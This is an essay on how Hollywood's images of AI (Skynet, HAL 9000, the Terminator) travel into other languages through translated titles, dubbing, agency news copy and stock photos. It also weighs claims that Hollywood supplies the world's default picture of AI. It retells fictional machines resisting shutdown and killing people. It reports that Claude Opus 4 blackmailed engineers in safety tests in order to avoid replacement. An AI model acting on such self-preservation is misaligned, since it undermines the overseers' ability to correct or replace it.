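# How Hollywood's images of AI spread into stories and news in other languages

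## The films, their recurring plots and four ways of borrowing from them

An AI narrative is a story about intelligent machines. Novelists and film-makers tell them, as do journalists, company press offices and scientists who write for the public. In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national science academy, published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a report on four workshops it held with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. The report covers fiction and non-fiction together, on the grounds that both influence how people research, receive and regulate AI.

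A handful of Hollywood films supply much of the imagery of AI in the English-speaking world. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, repeat a common judgement that the *Terminator* series has shaped public ideas of AI since 1984. They are more careful about the rest of the world, finding it plausible that American cultural reach has made these machines known everywhere, but in need of checking. How far storytellers, newspapers and audiences in other languages have adopted the films is therefore an empirical question. The question also has a technical side, because the language models behind chatbots learn from the same kinds of text, including novels and news reports.

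### The films

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), a company builds a computer network called Skynet to run the United States' strategic defences. Skynet becomes intelligent, decides that all humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war to exterminate them. In 2029, when the human survivors are close to victory, it sends an assassin back to 1984 to kill their leader's mother before he is born. The sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), gives Skynet a more specific motive. Its operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to shut it down, so it fires missiles at Russia to provoke a counterstrike against the Americans.

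Skynet itself hardly ever appears on screen. Audiences instead see the Terminator, an assassin with a metal skeleton under human flesh, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger. Near the end of the first film, an exploding tanker burns the flesh away, and the skeleton gets up, red eyes glowing, and resumes the chase. The film is therefore best known for the name of a bodiless network and the image of a robot that carries out its orders. In the second film, the human resistance reprograms a Terminator and sends it back in time as a bodyguard. Bode and colleagues use this "Good Terminator" to argue that even films about killer robots mix helpful machines with harmful ones.

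HAL 9000, in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is an older and much quieter machine. HAL runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter. It has a soft voice and no body apart from the ship, and the film mostly shows it as a camera lens with a glowing red and yellow dot. When HAL reports a fault in an antenna and appears to be wrong, two astronauts hide in a pod to discuss disconnecting it, and HAL reads their lips. It kills one of them outside the ship and cuts the life support of the crew members in hibernation. It refuses to let the other astronaut, David Bowman, back in, telling him the mission is too important for him to endanger. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's modules one at a time. The film leaves HAL's reasons ambiguous, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name explains them. HAL had a duty to report accurately but was ordered to hide the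 mission's purpose from the crew, and with the crew dead it would no longer have to lie.

*The Matrix* (1999) opens long after humanity has lost a war against its machines, which now farm human bodies for energy and keep people docile inside a simulated world. In *I, Robot* (2004), a robot manufacturer's central computer, VIKI, concludes that people will drive themselves extinct unless they are stopped. To protect humanity, it reinterprets the rules that forbid robots to harm humans and sends household robots into the streets to impose a curfew.

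All five films contain an uprising plot, in which machines escape human control and turn on their makers, though HAL rebels alone. The plot is older than Hollywood, and Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* used it in 1920. Some uprising plots include a narrower trope, the computer that refuses to be switched off. (A trope is a character, image or plot that recurs across many works.) HAL is the model for this one, and the Skynet of the second film follows it. VIKI and the machines of *The Matrix* rebel for other reasons.

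Hollywood's dangerous machines differ in body as well as in motive. Bode and colleagues sort them into disembodied superintelligences like HAL, humanlike and often gendered robots such as Ava in *Ex Machina*, and the robot soldiers of *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Humanlike bodies are far more common in fiction than in engineering, partly for practical reasons. Film and television need bodies on screen, as the Royal Society points out, and viewers identify easily with a robot played by a human actor.

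### Four hopes and four fears

Uprising is only one of the English-language stories about AI. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear. In their account, control links each hope to its fear. For instance, intelligent weapons give a state power over its enemies as long as it controls them, but losing control leads to an uprising.

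Much later research has adopted the scheme. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) provides a British baseline. The survey described each of the eight stories in a single sentence to a sample of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. The percentages show how many respondents had come across each story in the media or in conversation.

| Hope | Had heard it | Parallel fear | Had heard it |
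|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI medicine keeps people alive far longer | 19% | Inhumanity: people become more machine than human and lose their identity | 13% |
| Ease: machines do the work that people would rather not do | 53% | Obsolescence: machines put people out of work | 55% |
| Gratification: AI satisfies desires, up to being the perfect friend | 16% | Alienation: people come to prefer machines to each other | 20% |
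| Dominance: AI gives its owners military power over others | 30% | Uprising: that power turns on the people who built it | 44% |

Stories about work ranked first and uprising third. Uprising concerned 45% of respondents and excited 7%. But respondents read only that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than humans, with no mention of war or an attack, so the 44% does not measure how many Britons know the plot of *The Terminator*. The figure for obsolescence needs similar care, because the survey's wording mistakenly combined job loss with the loss of human company.

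The same survey asked people to describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots. Only 14 mentioned fiction, of whom six named Steven Spielberg's *AI: Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues rightly consider the number too small to support conclusions, but it suggests that a researcher who looks only for film titles will find very little, even in a country where people can watch the films without translation.

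Bode and colleagues describe the 300 works as chiefly Western and English-language, and Cave and colleagues present the eight categories as an account of "Anglophone Western narratives", where "Anglophone" means produced in English or in English-speaking countries. The sample includes *Terminator*, *The Matrix*, *Alien* and *Star Wars*. It is therefore good evidence of the kinds of story available to an English-speaking audience, and it counters the idea that this audience hears only about killer robots. But it doesn't show how prominent each kind is, because the scheme pairs four hopes with four fears, which makes them look balanced regardless of how large an audience each one has.

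The sample consists of English-language works, so it cannot settle anything about Korean novels or Brazilian television. If people in another country recognise the eight stories in a poll, that shows they know the stories, but not that the stories came from Hollywood. A questionnaire limited to those eight would also miss any story that the English-language works lack.

### Name, image, plot and frame

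Borrowing is the reuse of a foreign work's name, image, plot or way of framing a subject. People who argue about Hollywood's influence often have different kinds of borrowing in mind, so it helps to separate them with an example. A Lisbon newspaper might print this headline, in Portuguese, above a picture of a metal skull with red eyes: "Skynet wakes up: AI refuses to be switched off. Can humans keep control?"

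The word "Skynet" is borrowed at the level of the name. If the article never explains the word, it is also a stock reference, a film, character or picture that a journalist uses as shorthand for AI, which implies that the editors expect Portuguese readers to know it. The skull is borrowed at the level of the image. The refusal to be switched off is borrowed at the level of the plot, because HAL also refuses, and a writer can retell that plot without naming HAL or showing its lens. The closing question is borrowed at the level of the frame, the choice of what the subject is about. The question in this headline is whether humans will stay in charge, and a bolder editor would have asked whether they will survive. A journalist could instead ask whether the same AI system works, what it costs, who profits from it or whose job it will take.

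The headline "No Skynet here: hospital's new AI only reads X-rays" keeps the name but rejects the plot, since its point is that nothing of the kind will happen. An article on a bank that replaces its call centre with a chatbot might carry the red-eyed skull from *The Terminator* above a story about obsolescence. "Ministers demand guarantees that people will control AI" uses only the frame. A Portuguese thriller about a tunnel-boring computer that traps the engineers who come to disconnect it would have almost all of HAL's plot, but searching its text for the names of American films might turn up nothing.

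Hollywood has itself borrowed names and ideas without the plots they came with. The screenplay of *I, Robot* began as a murder mystery called *Hardwired*, unconnected to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The studio later decided to use the title of Asimov's 1950 story collection, and the screenwriter, Jeff Vintar, worked in Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and renamed the heroine after one of his characters. The film's robots seize power, although Asimov had started writing robot stories in protest against what he called the Frankenstein complex, the habit of portraying robots as a menace.

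The levels also differ in how strongly they indicate where something came from. A writer in Lisbon would not independently come up with the name "Skynet" for a hostile AI, and a red-eyed metal skull is nearly as strong a sign of borrowing. A plot is weaker evidence, because writers in several languages have long told stories about creations that rebel. Also, if a laboratory really did watch a model work around a shutdown command, a plain news report of the test would resemble HAL's story without borrowing from it.

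A shared frame is the weakest evidence of borrowing. The Royal Society cites an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles in which control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI. The same concern emerged when members of the British public met scientists to discuss machine learning in health care, marketing and policing. The films may have caused this concern, or they may reflect it. A newspaper that frames AI as a problem of control has therefore not necessarily borrowed from Hollywood.

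Mentions of a film's title are therefore a doubtful measure of its influence, although they are the easiest thing to count. A count of "Terminator" in a newspaper archive includes articles that mention the film to mock it and misses the thriller about the tunnel-boring computer.

### What a language model picks up from the stories

A language model's first and largest round of training uses a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text from which it learns to predict what comes next. At each step, the training program compares the model's guess at the next word or piece of a word with the real one, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real one slightly more probable. Over billions of steps, the model becomes good at continuing all sorts of documents as their writers would. It can learn how AIs behave in these documents without anyone writing a rule. If the computer fights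 back in most passages where a crew tries to disconnect it, the model will give fighting back a high probability when it continues such a passage. Developers then apply post-training, which turns the model into an assistant with particular behaviour. That assistant is itself an AI character of a kind the model has already read about. The model's alignment prior is the mix of good and bad conduct it expects from such a character before any post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, which holds that text describing AIs as dangerous makes models trained on it behave worse. They found an effect that post-training weakened but did not remove.

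The four levels of borrowing probably don't matter equally. The word "Skynet" in a Portuguese article on hospital software gives almost no information about what an AI does when someone tries to switch it off, while a retold plot gives an example, whatever its language and whether or not it names a film. Including Portuguese, Japanese or Hindi text in a corpus could therefore shift a model's expectations if the machines in those stories behave differently from HAL and Skynet. If they behave the same way, the extra languages mostly repeat examples already in the English text.

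## How the imagery crosses into other languages: titles, dubbing, news copy and stock pictures

Most foreign audiences see a Hollywood film only after it has been localised, which can mean that a distributor gives it a new title, a studio dubs or subtitles it, or a translator rewrites a joke. Journalists and picture editors then pass parts of the film on to readers who may never have watched it. Any of these people can keep the plot without the film's name, or keep only a picture. Later writers in that language can use only the parts that remain as shorthand for AI.

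### Titles and dubbed names

In Poland, *The Terminator* came out as *Elektroniczny morderca*, "electronic murderer". GAPLA's *Elektroniczny morderca*, a poster record in the Polish film archive, lists both titles for a 1987 design by Jakub Erol with a print run of 8,380.

The choice fitted the custom of the time. In *Working Titles*, Hołobut, Rapacz and Stelmach (2024) studied the Polish titles of 5,585 foreign films that reached cinemas between 1945 and 1989, when the state ran all film distribution, and of 33,794 later ones. Under communism, Polish distributors translated most titles. By about 2020 they kept almost a third exactly as they were, which may reflect the growing influence of distribution companies with close ties to the big studios. The two periods come from different databases, so the comparison is rough, but the direction is clear enough. After 1989 the numeral "2" also became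 the fourth most common content word in the Polish titles of foreign films. Numbered sequels rely on a familiar name to sell, so distributors have a good reason not to change it. By 2019 the programme of the Polish festival Tofifest listed the 1984 film as *Terminator* and the sequel as *Terminator 2: Dzień sądu*, so the first film now has two Polish titles.

Title choices varied just as much elsewhere. The language-learning company Babbel writes in its magazine that most countries kept something close to the original title and a few chose something different. The poster database CineMaterial lists twelve alternative titles, eight of which are translations that don't use any form of the English word. The two accounts are compatible, because a list of alternatives leaves out countries that changed little or nothing. Denmark is missing from the list, and the Danish Film Institute's entry for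 *The Terminator* shows that the film opened there in February 1985 as *Terminator*.

| Language | Title | Literal meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish (1987) | *Elektroniczny morderca* | Electronic murderer | GAPLA |
| Hungarian | *A halálosztó* | The dealer of death | Babbel |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | *O Exterminador Implacável* | The relentless exterminator | Babbel |
| Turkish | *Yok edici* | Destroyer | CineMaterial |
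| Greek | *Ο Εξολοθρευτής* | The exterminator | CineMaterial |
| Russian | *Терминатор* | "Terminator" in Cyrillic letters | CineMaterial |
| Japanese | *ターミネーター* | "Terminator" in Japanese script | CineMaterial |
| Danish | *Terminator* | Unchanged apart from the article | Danish Film Institute |

Russian, Japanese and Danish journalists can use the title of "The Terminator" as a stock reference because it is a strange foreign word in their languages and can hardly mean anything but the film. The Hungarian and Greek titles consist of ordinary words, so writers who use them have to rely on context or capital letters to make readers think of Schwarzenegger. But a translated title can be more informative. The Polish one describes the killer as electronic, whereas nothing in the English title suggests a machine.

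*The Terminator* is called *O Exterminador do Futuro* in Brazil, a different title from the one used in Portugal, and the film service MUBI offers it under that name today. The phrase means "the exterminator from the future", but in Portuguese it can equally mean "the exterminator of the future", so a headline writer could apply it to a minister who cuts the school budget. Distributors kept the title for the sequels, and the Brazilian site Escotilha (2015) announced the fifth film as *O Exterminador do Futuro: Gênesis*. The English name is also used in Brazil. In a preview of a weekend of science fiction films, the newspaper Correio da Manhã (2025) calls James Cameron the film-maker behind "Terminator". The organisers had scheduled a panel debate on AI and society before the film, which the newspaper describes as Arnold Schwarzenegger machine-gunning the human race. A reader who knows the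 actor could recognise the film from that description without its title.

Many American films have different Chinese titles in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Tsoi (2022), in *Translation of Hollywood Film Titles*, compared the titles of 2,472 Hollywood films from 1989 to 2018 across the three markets. Mainland distributors tended to stay closest to the original and often wrote foreign names phonetically, while Hong Kong distributors tended to invent new titles. *Elektra* (2005) kept its heroine's name on the mainland, became "Black Angel" in Hong Kong and got a title about a phantom killer in Taiwan. The three titles share no Chinese characters. A search for one could therefore miss news stories that use another, even though all are nominally in the same written language.

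Dubbing can also change the names inside a film. *HAL takes over* (2023), a course handout from Université Paris 1, gives the computer's name in the French version of *2001* as CARL 500. A handout is weaker evidence than a film record, but if it is right, French viewers who grew up with the dubbed film know the red lens and soft voice by a different name. "Carl" is also an ordinary first name, so readers could easily miss the reference in a headline. French speakers still encounter the original name, however. The handout itself uses HAL throughout, explains difficult English words and presents the scene at the pod bay doors as an early version of today's fears about artificial general intelligence. Some French students therefore learn the American name in a language class, along with an interpretation of the plot.

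In the original *Terminator 2*, Schwarzenegger's robot says "Hasta la vista, baby", and part of the joke is that the phrase is foreign. In Spain it would have been ordinary Spanish, so, as Babbel explains, the dubbed robot says "Sayonara, baby". A Spanish columnist who signs off with those words is quoting the film. Subtitles interfere less with names and catchphrases because the audience still hears the original voices.

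A Polish review from 1987 conveys the full uprising plots of both *2001* and *The Terminator* without naming HAL or Skynet. The critic Mirosław Derecki, writing in *Ekran i widz*, a column for the magazine *Kamena*, describes HAL as the great computer of an interplanetary ship and Skynet as electronic devices that control missile launchers and start a nuclear war. The headline warns readers to beware of the cyborg.

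But Derecki changes the plots. In the review, Kubrick's machine overcomes its built-in safeguards and wants to make the astronaut its subject, and Cameron's robots try to rule the survivors of the war. In the films, HAL is protecting a mission and Skynet is trying to exterminate everyone. Derecki gives the machines a wish to rule instead, which fits the review's opening claim that the revolt of robots against human dominance is a favourite subject of science fiction writers. The review is good evidence that the two American films reached the Polish magazine *Kamena*. Because the magazine's readers evidently already knew the idea of a robot uprising, it is poor evidence that the films introduced that plot.

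The film's imagery reached Poland through its poster too. Film on Paper's *The Terminator / B1 / Poland* (2015) describes Erol's poster as a stylised silhouette of Schwarzenegger with coloured circles, some of which represent the red eyes of the metal skeleton. The American poster used a photograph of the actor, and the British one used a painting of the damaged robot. Erol used neither image, so a Pole in 1987 could have seen the Terminator on the street as a pair of red eyes above the words "electronic murderer".

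### Skynet and Tianwang

"Skynet" translates literally into Chinese as 天网 (Tianwang), "sky net", which is also the name of a state network of surveillance cameras and of a campaign against corrupt officials who have fled abroad. English-language writers often translate both names as "Skynet", and some have concluded that the Chinese government named its programmes after the computer in *The Terminator*.

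The phrase has a much older source in the *Laozi*, the Daoist classic also known as the *Daodejing*, which describes heaven's net as wide-meshed yet letting nothing slip through. The character 天 means both "sky" and "heaven", and in modern Chinese the line is a proverb about wrongdoers who get caught in the end. The phrase would therefore suit a camera network or a hunt for fugitives even if nobody involved had seen an American film.

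The evidence for a link to the *Terminator* films concerns a company's video wall rather than the Chinese state's cameras. The University of Hong Kong's *Skynet 天網*, a bilingual entry on an interpreting website, puts two press extracts from September 2017 under one heading. The English one, from *The Economist*, describes a wall of video screens at the office of Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition start-up. The screens showed, among other things, employees waiting for a lift, with a white frame around each face and a name beside it. *The Economist* reports that the wall was called "Skynet" after the AI system in the films. The Chinese extract, from the Hong Kong newspaper *Ming Pao*, is about the state's cameras and doesn't mention a film. A programme on state television had put their number at more than 20 million and called them 中國天網, "China's Tianwang". *Ming Pao* adds that internet users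 found the system frightening and compared life under it to living in a zoo.

One extract reports, without giving a source, that Megvii borrowed the film's name for one wall. There is no comparable report about the government. Asked about the wall's Orwellian look, Megvii's chief executive, Yin Qi, answered that it "helps catch bad guys". That is closer to the proverb than to Skynet, a machine that does not distinguish bad guys from anyone else. A reader who finds the two extracts together could easily assume that the name in the second also comes from the film.

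Officials could still have had *The Terminator* in mind. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) argues that the dark vision of *2001* had no influence in mainland China because the country was mostly closed to the outside world before the 1980s. That explains why an older generation might not think of Hollywood first, but it doesn't rule out a 1984 film as an influence on programmes of this century. Some officials surely knew the film and may have enjoyed the coincidence. But it is hard to see why a government that wants the public to trust its cameras would name them after a computer that destroys humanity, when a respectable proverb offers the same two characters. Only the people who chose the name could settle the matter. For now, separate origins are the better explanation for the state programmes, though the film may well be the source of Megvii's joke.

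Chinese is an exception to the rule that a borrowed name is strong evidence of Hollywood's influence. "Skynet" was translated as "Tianwang", a phrase that already existed, so using it doesn't show that the speaker took it from the film. The translation probably also suggests justice to Chinese viewers in a way that "Skynet" does not to Americans. When a Chinese official says "Tianwang" in an interview and the interpreter says "Skynet", the English-speaking reporter hears a reference to *The Terminator* that the official may never have made.

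### News copy

Film references reach foreign newspapers through interviews and through agency copy. Agencies such as Reuters, Agence France-Presse and the Associated Press sell the same article to newsrooms in many countries, where editors translate it, cut it to length and give it a new headline. If a researcher tells an agency reporter that a new model "isn't Skynet", an editor will hesitate to change the quotation, although a Hungarian editor may want to add a few words about what Skynet is. If the comparison is the reporter's own, an editor can easily cut it. An editor who finds the article dull can just as easily add one.

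The films appear unevenly in news copy, as a story from May 2026 shows. In safety tests, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 had threatened engineers who were going to replace it, and the company traced this to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That sentence doesn't mention fiction or name any film or character, and "internet text" also includes news reports and forum arguments about dangerous AI.

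In *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, written for the broadcaster Euronews, Leistner (2026) presents the blackmail attempts as a story about fiction. Leistner blames fictional stories online in the opening line, then asks readers whether they have ever identified too strongly with a character in a book or series. The English edition names no films. It ends with a warning about AI's owners from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says authoritarian governments could use the technology for surveillance and control.

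The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) gives the names that Leistner left out. It lists Reddit threads about Skynet, fan fiction about HAL 9000 and decades of science fiction about paranoid machines, and says popular culture has depicted for some seventy years what an intelligent machine would do if someone tried to switch it off. It also mentions earnest essays on misalignment, so its list is wider than fiction. None of these examples is in Anthropic's sentence as either outlet quotes it. The sentence itself came through nearly whole, with one small difference that appeared before any translation. Leistner's version has "the original source of the behaviour" and The Next Web's has "the source of the behaviour".

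Suppose an editor in Warsaw or São Paulo wanted to run the story. A translation of Leistner's article would describe a machine that blackmails people to stay in operation, with no hint of Hollywood's influence. A translation of The Next Web's article would name Skynet and HAL, and a French translator would have to choose between HAL and CARL. The difference would depend on which English article the editor happened to see, not on Polish or Brazilian ideas about AI. If newspapers in the two cities translated different articles, someone who later counted the film titles in each might mistake the difference for one between national cultures.

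### Stock pictures

AI is hard to photograph, because a language model has no body and the data centre it runs in looks much like any other warehouse. Most newsrooms therefore illustrate articles about AI with pictures from libraries such as Getty Images, Shutterstock or Adobe Stock, which license the same files all over the world. Photographers and illustrators upload their work with keywords attached. An editor in Lisbon who types "inteligência artificial" searches much the same collection as an editor in Chicago who types "artificial intelligence", and both find white humanoid robots, glowing blue brains and metal hands reaching for human ones. Pictures that sell well tend to rank higher in later searches, and contributors who see what sells make more of it. This can happen even if no one involved believes that AI resembles a robot, because editors are short of time and want pictures that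 readers will recognise.

Stock pictures need no translation, unlike film titles and dialogue, so a reader in Lisbon has no reason to think of them as foreign. In 1987 the Polish distributor of *The Terminator* had an artist draw the character afresh, but a modern newsroom downloads the same robot as everybody else. The film itself also began with an image. Cameron was still an inexperienced director when he saw a metallic robot skull in a nightmare, according to Escotilha, and he built the film around it.

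A stock picture of a humanoid robot has no plot, and on its own it is weak evidence of Hollywood's influence. People knew robots from fiction, toys and car factories long before picture libraries went online. Red eyes in a metal skull point to *The Terminator*, but a friendly white android with a touchscreen could come from almost anywhere.

News outlets that share picture suppliers can still run images other than robots. Leistner's article on "evil AI" carries an Associated Press photograph of Anthropic's website and logo on a computer screen in New York, taken that February. News agencies sell photographs along with their text, and when a particular company is in the news, there is something real to photograph. Robots are more likely to appear with articles about AI in general, where there is no specific company, product or person to show.

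### What a word search gets wrong

Counting mentions of "HAL", "Skynet" and "Terminator" in newspaper archives is an unreliable way to measure this spread, because some of these names have other meanings. In India, HAL is Hindustan Aeronautics Limited, a military aircraft maker that is constantly in the news. In France, HAL is an online archive of research papers. Counting only articles that also mention AI does not work well, since the French archive includes papers on AI, and an Indian article about AI in fighter aircraft may well mention the company that builds them. For Tianwang, the Chinese name for Skynet, this filter makes the problem worse. Tianwang is also the name of a surveillance network, and articles about that network are quite likely to discuss face recognition.

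Texts that a search misses are harder to notice because there is no result to check. Derecki's review is about the two films that matter most here, but a search for "HAL" or "Skynet" would not find it. The robot's name occurs once, with a Polish case ending, as "Terminatora", so a whole-word search for "Terminator" also fails. The film's Polish title appears as *Elektroniczny morderca*, *Elektronicznego mordercy* and *Elektronicznym mordercy*, depending on the grammar of the sentence. A search for the usual spelling of the actor's name fails too, because the review spells it with "Sz" at the start.

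A developer who wants to keep stories about hostile machines out of a pretraining corpus faces the same problem. A filter built from English film names would remove an article whose writer mentions Skynet only to dismiss it, but keep the review in which Derecki tells the uprising plot twice.

A better search starts from a separate list for each language, containing the local titles in all their grammatical forms, the names and catchphrases from the dubbed version, and the usual spellings of the actors' names. Chinese needs separate lists for the mainland, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Someone who reads the language must then check a sample of the hits and discard those about aircraft and cameras. They should also read a sample of AI articles in which the search found nothing, which is the only way to estimate how many retold plots it missed.

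## The view that Hollywood supplies the world's default picture of AI

Although word searches are unreliable, some researchers think it is already clear that Hollywood supplies the world's default picture of AI. *Imagining AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2024), a collection of essays on how different cultures picture intelligent machines, starts from the claim that Hollywood narratives dominate perceptions of AI "in the English-speaking West and beyond". Only the words "and beyond" extend this claim to other languages, so it matters what evidence supports them.

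Dihal says in the Research Comms Podcast's *Interview with AI expert, Dr Kanta Dihal* that Hollywood's stories reach other parts of the world because they accompany the technology, and that they clash there with local ideas of intelligent machines that may be much older. On this account, a country that imports American software also imports the advertisements, press coverage and jokes that surround it, even if nobody there watches the films. Dihal, Hollanek and colleagues (2021), in *Imagining a Future with Intelligent Machines*, single out *The Terminator* and *I, Robot* as disproportionately influential, and argue that such visions have affected how people use AI around the world. They add that the people who imagined AI in the twentieth century and the people who tried to build it came from the same narrow elite, mostly English-speaking white men, which would help to explain why the stories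 and the technology spread together.

This view allows that other traditions exist, since a default picture is the one people fall back on when nobody has suggested another. Most of *Imagining AI* is about these other traditions, and Dihal led a project, Global AI Narratives, that held workshops around the world to record them. In a seminar abstract for Imperial College London, Dihal argues that many of these perspectives end up at the margins as AI spreads from its origins in 1950s America.

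Neither Cave nor Dihal sets the argument out step by step, but their remarks fit together roughly like this:

1. A few American films dominate the way English speakers picture AI.
2. American films and English-language books reach other countries far more than foreign films and books reach English speakers.
3. People who see the same images often enough come to use them as shorthand for AI.
4. No other country's stories about AI have comparable reach.
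5. Hollywood's images are therefore the default picture of AI in most of the world.

### What the British survey can support

In the podcast interview, Dihal's evidence about English speakers comes from a survey of the British public. Dihal says it showed that the films that "influenced most people" were *The Terminator*, Spielberg's *AI* and *I, Robot*. This is presumably the survey that Cave and colleagues published in 2019, which the market research company GfK ran for the BBC using an online panel of more than 20,000 people. The 85% who had heard of AI were then asked how they would describe it to a friend. They answered before seeing a definition of AI or any of the eight stories, so nothing in the questionnaire had prompted them to think of films.

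Very few of the descriptions mentioned fiction. Besides Spielberg's film and *The Terminator*, two people named *Star Trek*, one named *I, Robot* and one named *Star Wars*. Nobody named *2001* or *The Matrix*. The three films Dihal named were mentioned nine times in total. Cave and colleagues didn't ask people which films had influenced them. The podcast's host edited the interview for length, and Dihal may have had a wider body of research in mind, but the published numbers don't support her remark.

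The results from Cave and colleagues neither confirm nor refute this view. People explaining AI to a friend are unlikely to start by listing films, and they can remember an image long after forgetting the film's title. Cave and colleagues attribute the many mentions of robots partly to films that give AI a body and partly to the real overlap between robotics and AI. They recommend interviewing people about where their ideas came from. Nobody has measured whether a few films dominate English speakers' ideas of AI, though it is a reasonable guess from what cinemas and newspapers have shown them. Cave and colleagues also warn against extending their results to the rest of the world. Surveys in France, India and Japan are a better guide to audiences there.

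### Cinema tickets and translated books

American films still sell more tickets than those of any other country, though their lead is shrinking. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Asia drives global box office growth while European films hold strong locally* (2026) puts their share of the world's cinema admissions at 52% in 2025, down from 63% in 2019. Both figures include admissions in the United States, so the share abroad is lower. In Europe, where no home audience raises the figure, American films took 62% of admissions in 2025, and American studios made 18 of the 20 most popular films.

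Films made outside Hollywood tend to sell a larger share of their tickets at home. Ten of the 20 most successful European films of 2025 sold more than 80% of their tickets in their own country. The Chinese animation *Ne Zha 2* became the first film from outside the American studios to top the world chart, with almost €1.8 billion. Xinhua's *Hollywood's fading charm in China and why US tariffs are making it worse* (2025) puts its takings in China alone at about $2.11 billion, roughly the same sum, so few people outside China paid to see it.

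Asia is still a problem for the argument. Slides from the European Audiovisual Observatory's *FOCUS 2026* (2026) show that Asian cinemas sold more than half of the world's tickets. Indian films had 90% of admissions in India, Chinese films 74% in China and Japanese films 76% in Japan, where American films had only 20%. Japanese films also sold 45% of their tickets in other countries.

Books show a similar mixture. German publishers brought out 8,465 translations as first editions in 2025, according to *Buchmarkt kompakt 2025/2026* (2026), a market summary from the Börsenverein des Deutschen Buchhandels, the German book trade association. Translations made up 16.1% of all first editions and 26.9% of those in fiction. English was the most important source language, ahead of Japanese and French, though the ranking doesn't show by how much. For comics and cartoons, the share of translations was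 90.1%. Japanese probably ranks second because of manga, so a German teenager may well encounter robots in Japanese stories before encountering them in American ones.

These figures cover films and books in general, most of which have nothing to do with AI. The three most popular films in Europe in 2025 were *Minecraft*, *Lilo & Stitch* and *Zootopia 2*. *The Terminator* is more than forty years old, and most people who see it now watch it on television, on disc or online. Ticket sales for 2025 therefore measure how easily the next American film about AI could reach a foreign audience, but they are very little help in estimating how many people in Jakarta or Lima have seen the old ones.

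### The decline in China

American films' share of China's annual box office fell from 36% in 2018 to 30% in 2019 and 14% in 2024, according to data from the box-office tracker Maoyan obtained by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. No Hollywood film earned a billion yuan there in 2023 or 2024. The critics Xinhua interviewed blame tired franchises and stories remote from Chinese life. Policy is also part of the explanation. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, the China Film Administration announced that it would "moderately reduce" the number of American films it let in (CGTN, 2025). Chinese state media had an interest in describing Hollywood's decline as a matter of taste, but the decline began well before the 2025 tariffs.

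The figures for 2026 are less one-sided. In March, 11 newly released foreign films took 17.5% of the month's box office, according to *Hollywood hits falter in China despite strong North American box office* (Zhang, 2026). Over the summer, Chinese films took 71.71%, according to *China's 2026 summer movie season box office reaches $1.75 billion* (Jiang, 2026), which leaves about 28% for imports. *Spider-Man: Brand New Day* came fourth, earning more than a billion yuan, and *The Odyssey* came fifth. Huxiu's gloomy review of the season, *暑期档大复盘，中国电影还剩半口老血* (2026), attributes its growth to imports, since Chinese films earned less than they had the summer before. During the National Day holiday in October, the Chinese share rose to 78.7%, according to Yicai's *2026年国庆档电影票房11.65亿元 国产影片占比78.7%* (2026). Imports also include Japanese and European films, so the American share in 2026 was smaller than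 the import share.

The claim that American films pour into other countries is now weak for China, although it was much stronger less than a decade ago. A ten-year-old in China has had fewer chances to see Hollywood's robots in the cinema than a forty-year-old Chinese engineer has. Dihal's idea that the stories accompany the technology should also apply less to China, which has large AI companies of its own. If the idea is right, a survey should find that Hollywood's images have less influence on people who mainly use Chinese AI systems than on people who use American ones.

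### Known everywhere, first nowhere

The argument has a gap that better market figures would not close, because a story can be the default in its own country without having a worldwide audience. Suppose that 40% of people in every country know the Terminator, and that in each country outside the United States 60% know some local robot. The Terminator would be the best-known intelligent machine in the world, but it would come second everywhere except the United States. The fact that American films sell more tickets than Japanese films in Chile does not show that Hollywood supplies the default picture in Japan. That would require evidence that Japanese people think of Hollywood's machines before Japanese ones.

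Supporters of the view themselves point to a likely exception in Japan. In the podcast, Dihal calls Doraemon, a blue robot cat from the future, Japan's great mascot of artificial intelligence. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts this friendly cat with the hyper-aggressive machines of Western stories. If they are right about Doraemon, Hollywood does not supply Japan's default picture of AI, and the view can apply only to countries where no local machine is as familiar as Hollywood's.

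However, a large domestic film industry doesn't rule out Hollywood's influence. An Indian director can use a plot from *The Terminator* in a Tamil film, and every ticket will still count as one for a national film. The 90% share in India means that Indian audiences mostly watch Indian productions, but the robots in those productions may still come from Hollywood.

Hollywood's images of AI may be like English, which is the language people from different countries are most likely to share, even though most of them grew up speaking something else. This claim is more modest than Cave and Dihal's, and the evidence on films and books supports it better.

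### From seeing a film to thinking with it

A person can see *The Terminator* five times without thinking about AI through it, just as most people who have watched *Jurassic Park* don't picture dinosaurs when a doctor offers them a genetic test. People can also recognise the metal skull, or joke about it, without expecting any software to behave like Skynet. Journalists who know the film plausibly use it as shorthand, because they need an image that readers will recognise at once. The further claim that people expect real AI to resemble that image needs separate evidence.

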